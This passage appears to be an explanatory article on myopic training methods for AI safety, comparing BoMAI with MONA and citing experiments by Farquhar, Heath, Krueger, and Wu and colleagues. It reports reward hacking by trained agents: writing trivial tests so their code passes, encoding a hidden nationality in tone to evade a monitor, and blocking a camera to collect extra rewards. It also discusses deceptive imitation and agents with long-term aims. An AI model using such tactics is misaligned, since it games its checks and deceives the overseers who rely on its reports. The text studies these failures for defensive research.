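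In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers, and its best guess for both is 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to its average squared error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners trained with plain gradient descent again did not do this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the system better at predicting readers' clicks but also changed their interests more.

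The researchers designed these tiny environments to make the incentive easy to find. But a developer who trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best over many episodes applies the same kind of selection. Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases, but BoMAI's argument does not allow for any.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, shortens the horizon further. In its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, each action gets credit only for the reward at its own step. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, that reward includes an overseer's prediction of how much the action will help later, made without waiting to see what happens. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had shown how a world-model could steer BoMAI by underrating good answers.

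BoMAI plans across a whole episode, so it could use its first message to make the operator easier to persuade by the fifth. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for such plans. Farquhar and colleagues call the problem multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work only in combination and that its designers would not want.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and this score counted a tenth as much as the code's.

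Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, which gives the test-writing step a reward of 0.1, and the code then passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The total reward is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA doesn't, because the test-writing step gets 0.1 either way.

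The results matched this reasoning. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more measured reward, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. They believe this instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

In a second experiment, a model judged loan applications. The researchers had invented the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then decided from the rewritten text alone.

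Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA models' performance did not change. The researchers ran each method five times.

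The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural-network version from the original team's released data. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

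The DeepMind team also tried a set of auctions in which two agents could gain by taking turns to win at low prices. Ordinary training never settled on that strategy, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### What MONA leaves open

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each episode and used the episode's result as the approval. The agent learned to pass the nationality on to the frozen model, and the cheating returned.

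Farquhar and colleagues also prove, with causal diagrams similar to Cohen's, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after its current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets in that step, for instance by making a plan look better than it is. BoMAI's operator faces the same problem, because an answer can be more convincing than it should be.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. The agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step scores well by itself. Changing the horizon does not have a reliable effect either. In one decision problem from the paper's appendix, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

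MONA probably makes an agent less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to judge the move in advance would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they think people can still monitor and correct. They developed it for future systems whose plans people cannot judge.

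Heath tested an imperfect overseer by replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with the output of simple trained classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot shows that an imperfect overseer can make the agent much less useful, but it does not show that such an overseer would keep a capable agent from cheating.

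### From training signal to behaviour

In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested how closely a network's behaviour follows the reach of its training signal. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and a task whose best strategy can be calculated exactly. The network has to identify a hidden target, and before answering it can consult tools that give unreliable clues, with a penalty for each use.

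Networks rewarded only for the final result came to act like a planner that considers every future step, while networks rewarded for immediate progress acted like one that looks a single step ahead. Wu and colleagues then varied the credit each action got for later progress from 0 to 1, and the networks switched from short-sighted to far-sighted choices between 0.5 and 0.7. A small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed the same contrast between the two kinds of reward when given descriptions of the tools in ordinary English, even after the researchers reworded them.

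Rewarding a network at every step does not by itself make it short-sighted. When Wu and colleagues designed the step rewards so that their total favoured the same actions as the final result, the networks again acted like full planners. The networks' behaviour depended on whether an action got credit for what came later.

This is good evidence that developers can shape how far ahead a network acts, at least in small, structured tasks. But Wu and colleagues only compared the networks' choices with those of a few known strategies. They note that this comparison does not identify the algorithm inside the network, so it cannot show how the network would act in situations unlike its training.

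### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted aims?

Carlsmith gives an example in which training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to maximize coins over those ten minutes or over all time. If both aims lead to the same number of coins during training, gradient descent has no signal favoring the short-term aim. The same problem arises in BoMAI with the operator model and the memory model, whose relative weights never change while they make the same predictions.

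He compares this to evolution, which has never selected people for effects a trillion years away, although some people do care about such effects. Training could favor a long-term aim because it is simpler to represent, or fail to remove one because training tolerates some inefficiency. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this worry. They say a model whose developers gave it a "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training did not encourage.

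MONA's approval signal might even increase the risk. Later in his report, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop aims that outlast the episode, whether the episodes are long or short. An overseer who approves each step for its distant benefits is using short episodes to train for long-term goals. BoMAI's operator would be doing much the same when rewarding a promising research agenda.

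The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger is more hopeful. He proposed building a powerful optimiser whose goal concerns only its own next action, in the discussion under *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). For example, it might try to produce the answer that a trusted group of people would give after very long deliberation. Such a system could reason about distant consequences whenever those people would, but it would have no incentive to deceive anyone to bring them about.

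Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the work itself requires far-sighted reasoning. If a system designs a machine that produces the intended effects days later, something has reasoned about those effects, however short-sighted the system's parts look. A commenter called dxu added that if the system imitates a process that would deceive people, a good imitation will deceive them too, and an imitation too crude to copy the deception is probably too crude to copy the useful planning.

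Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, and said the solution was to imitate one that isn't deceptive. In his view, the reason to train a network to imitate a trustworthy process is that such processes are too slow to run directly.

BoMAI supports part of Hubinger's case by showing that an agent can reason far ahead without having long-term aims. It may have to reason about years of laboratory work to earn a reward for a cancer research plan, but it chooses its text only for the reward it gets before the door opens. BoMAI works this way because its designers wrote the planner. Hubinger was describing the kind of system to aim for, and a developer would still have to show that training had produced it. The experiments so far cannot show this, because a network with longer-term aims could make the same choices in all of them.

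### Where a network keeps its memory

BoMAI's safety theorem also needs a penalty on the memory that a world-model uses during an episode. A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while it works. It stores everything it picks up during an episode in its context (the text it has read and written so far) and its activations (the intermediate results of its calculations).

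A transformer stores some activations for every token in its context and can look them up later, so its memory grows during the episode. For example, a network with 32 layers might store two lists of 4,096 16-bit numbers per layer for each token. That is about 4.2 million bits per token, or 4.2 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens. A dangerous world-model that needed twenty more bits than a harmless one would easily fit in that memory.

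A recurrent network is closer to BoMAI's short tape because it carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next and cannot look back at earlier text. Developers could train many such networks, with summaries of different sizes, to predict the operator's rewards, then favour the network with the smallest summary among those that predicted well.

The weights would still be a problem, because a network uses them at every step, whereas BoMAI's machine cannot read its long tape during an episode. A network that had learned in training how people tamper with computers could use that knowledge without storing it in its summary. In this respect, weights resemble the machine's table of rules more than its long tape. BoMAI's prior penalises a large table, but a similar penalty on weights would also discourage the general knowledge that makes a network useful.

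Most trained agents also have no separate world-model to penalise, and limiting the memory of the whole agent may not have the same effect. Wu and colleagues measured how well they could recover a network's running estimate of the hidden target from its activations. The errors were similar whichever reward they had used in training, although the networks made different choices. If this is true more generally, short-sighted and far-sighted networks may keep track of the same facts and differ only in how they use them. A penalty on memory would then be the same for both.

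None of these experiments penalised memory within an episode. Without such a penalty, which of several equally well-fitting solutions a network learns depends on its inductive bias (its tendency to learn some functions rather than others). Networks generally favour simple functions, much as part of BoMAI's prior favours machines with fewer states. This bias could help or harm. Cohen and Hutter argue that honest prediction is simpler than prediction with a hidden purpose, but Carlsmith suggests that a goal that applies "over all time" might be simpler than one that applies "in the next ten minutes".

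The bias also depends on what the network learned earlier. While working on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in their tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this limited what it tried in training. BoMAI's designers choose its prior explicitly, but a pretrained network's starting tendencies come from a huge body of text that nobody has read in full.

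### Demonstrations, ratings and a mentor on call

Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text first, then improve it with demonstrations or people's ratings. Like learning from BoMAI's mentor, imitation uses behaviour supplied by people. But BoMAI's mentor takes over in the agent's current situation, when the agent expects to learn a lot. Training text and demonstrations mostly come from other situations, and their amount and content don't depend on what the network is unsure about.

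Ratings apply to the network's current behaviour, but only after the network has chosen an action. So the network does the exploring, which Cohen wanted to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that their models tried multi-step cheating under MONA as well as under ordinary training. MONA did not reinforce the cheating, but the attempt itself could do harm in a setting with real consequences.

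BoMAI decides when to call the mentor by calculating its expected information gain from the weights it gives to rival hypotheses. A single neural network does not keep a weighted set of hypotheses. Developers could train several networks and call the mentor whenever their predictions differ, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Their predictions would then match, and the system would not call the mentor.

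A transformer could in principle do better. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, for any learning algorithm in a broad class, some choice of weights makes a transformer approximate it as closely as one likes. The class includes an algorithm that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. If the transformer's probabilities are within ε of the algorithm's at every step, its expected total reward over H steps differs from the algorithm's by at most B × H × ε, where B is the maximum total reward. With ten steps, a maximum of 1 and an ε of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1.

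Training can also find good approximations. Wu and colleagues trained networks to copy three algorithms, including an exact Bayesian planner, and the networks matched them closely. However, the networks were given the reliability of every tool as part of the task, and nobody can give an agent the equivalent facts about a human operator.

MONA has a counterpart to BoMAI's Human-Level Intelligence Theorem. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect after it, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. This guarantee holds immediately because it assumes that an overseer already supplies the correct approval values, whereas BoMAI has to learn what the mentor would achieve and its guarantee holds only in the long run.

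### Agents outside the room

Current agents browse the web, run programs and edit code, and they use the results to decide what to do next. Their actions can change the outside world in ways that affect them before the episode ends, so an agent could benefit from outside power even if it cared only about the current episode.

MONA limits how far ahead training gives credit, but a single action could still do great damage, so MONA does not replace the room. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step smaller than the smallest action that could have an unacceptable effect. They add that this may severely constrain a system far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

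Developers could put a trained network in BoMAI's room, since the walls work the same way whatever program the computer runs. But training it there would be slow. A million steps, about as many as in the original Camera Dropbox runs, would take almost two years running nonstop at one minute per step. Developers could split the training across many rooms, but they would need many operators.

Training the network on human text before putting it in the room would be quicker, but it would undermine the informal argument that BoMAI is probably safe early on. That argument relies on the agent starting with little information about the outside world, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about computers, people and institutions before its first episode.

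### The authors' later view

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues hoped that BoMAI would inform safe approximations of general intelligence. They wrote that once someone had found a practical algorithm, designers might add the features that make BoMAI unambitious, "with proper analysis and justification". Cohen has since raised serious concerns about myopia and proposed a ban on sufficiently capable long-term planners. He and Hutter have also argued that imitating people is probably safe. Imitation retains the original design's mentor but drops the search for higher reward.

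The table compares the ideal agent with a trained network and with a finite toy, a simulated room whose programmer also writes the list of world-models.

| Assumption | Ideal BoMAI | Finite toy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares only about the current episode | Met by definition | Met by definition | Developers can confine the training signal, but the network's aims may extend further |
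| The true environment is on the agent's list | Assumed | Met if the programmer includes it | Not met for the real world |
| The mentor's true policy is on the agent's list | Assumed | Met if the programmer includes it | Not met; there is usually no explicit list |
| The agent plans with its most probable world-model | Met by definition, but no computer can calculate it | Met | Usually not met; there is no separate world-model |
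| Accurate world-models that are not benign need more memory than the true one | Assumed, with serious doubts | Met if the programmer arranges it | Unknown; ordinary training has no matching penalty |
| The agent calls a mentor when it expects to learn a lot | Met by definition | Met | Approximations only, such as disagreement between several networks |
| Outside events that the agent causes cannot affect the current episode's rewards | Assumed; depends on the room | Met if the programmer arranges it | Possible in a sealed room, but not met by agents with network access |
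| Nobody tampers with the agent's computer | Assumed | Met inside the simulation | Not guaranteed |
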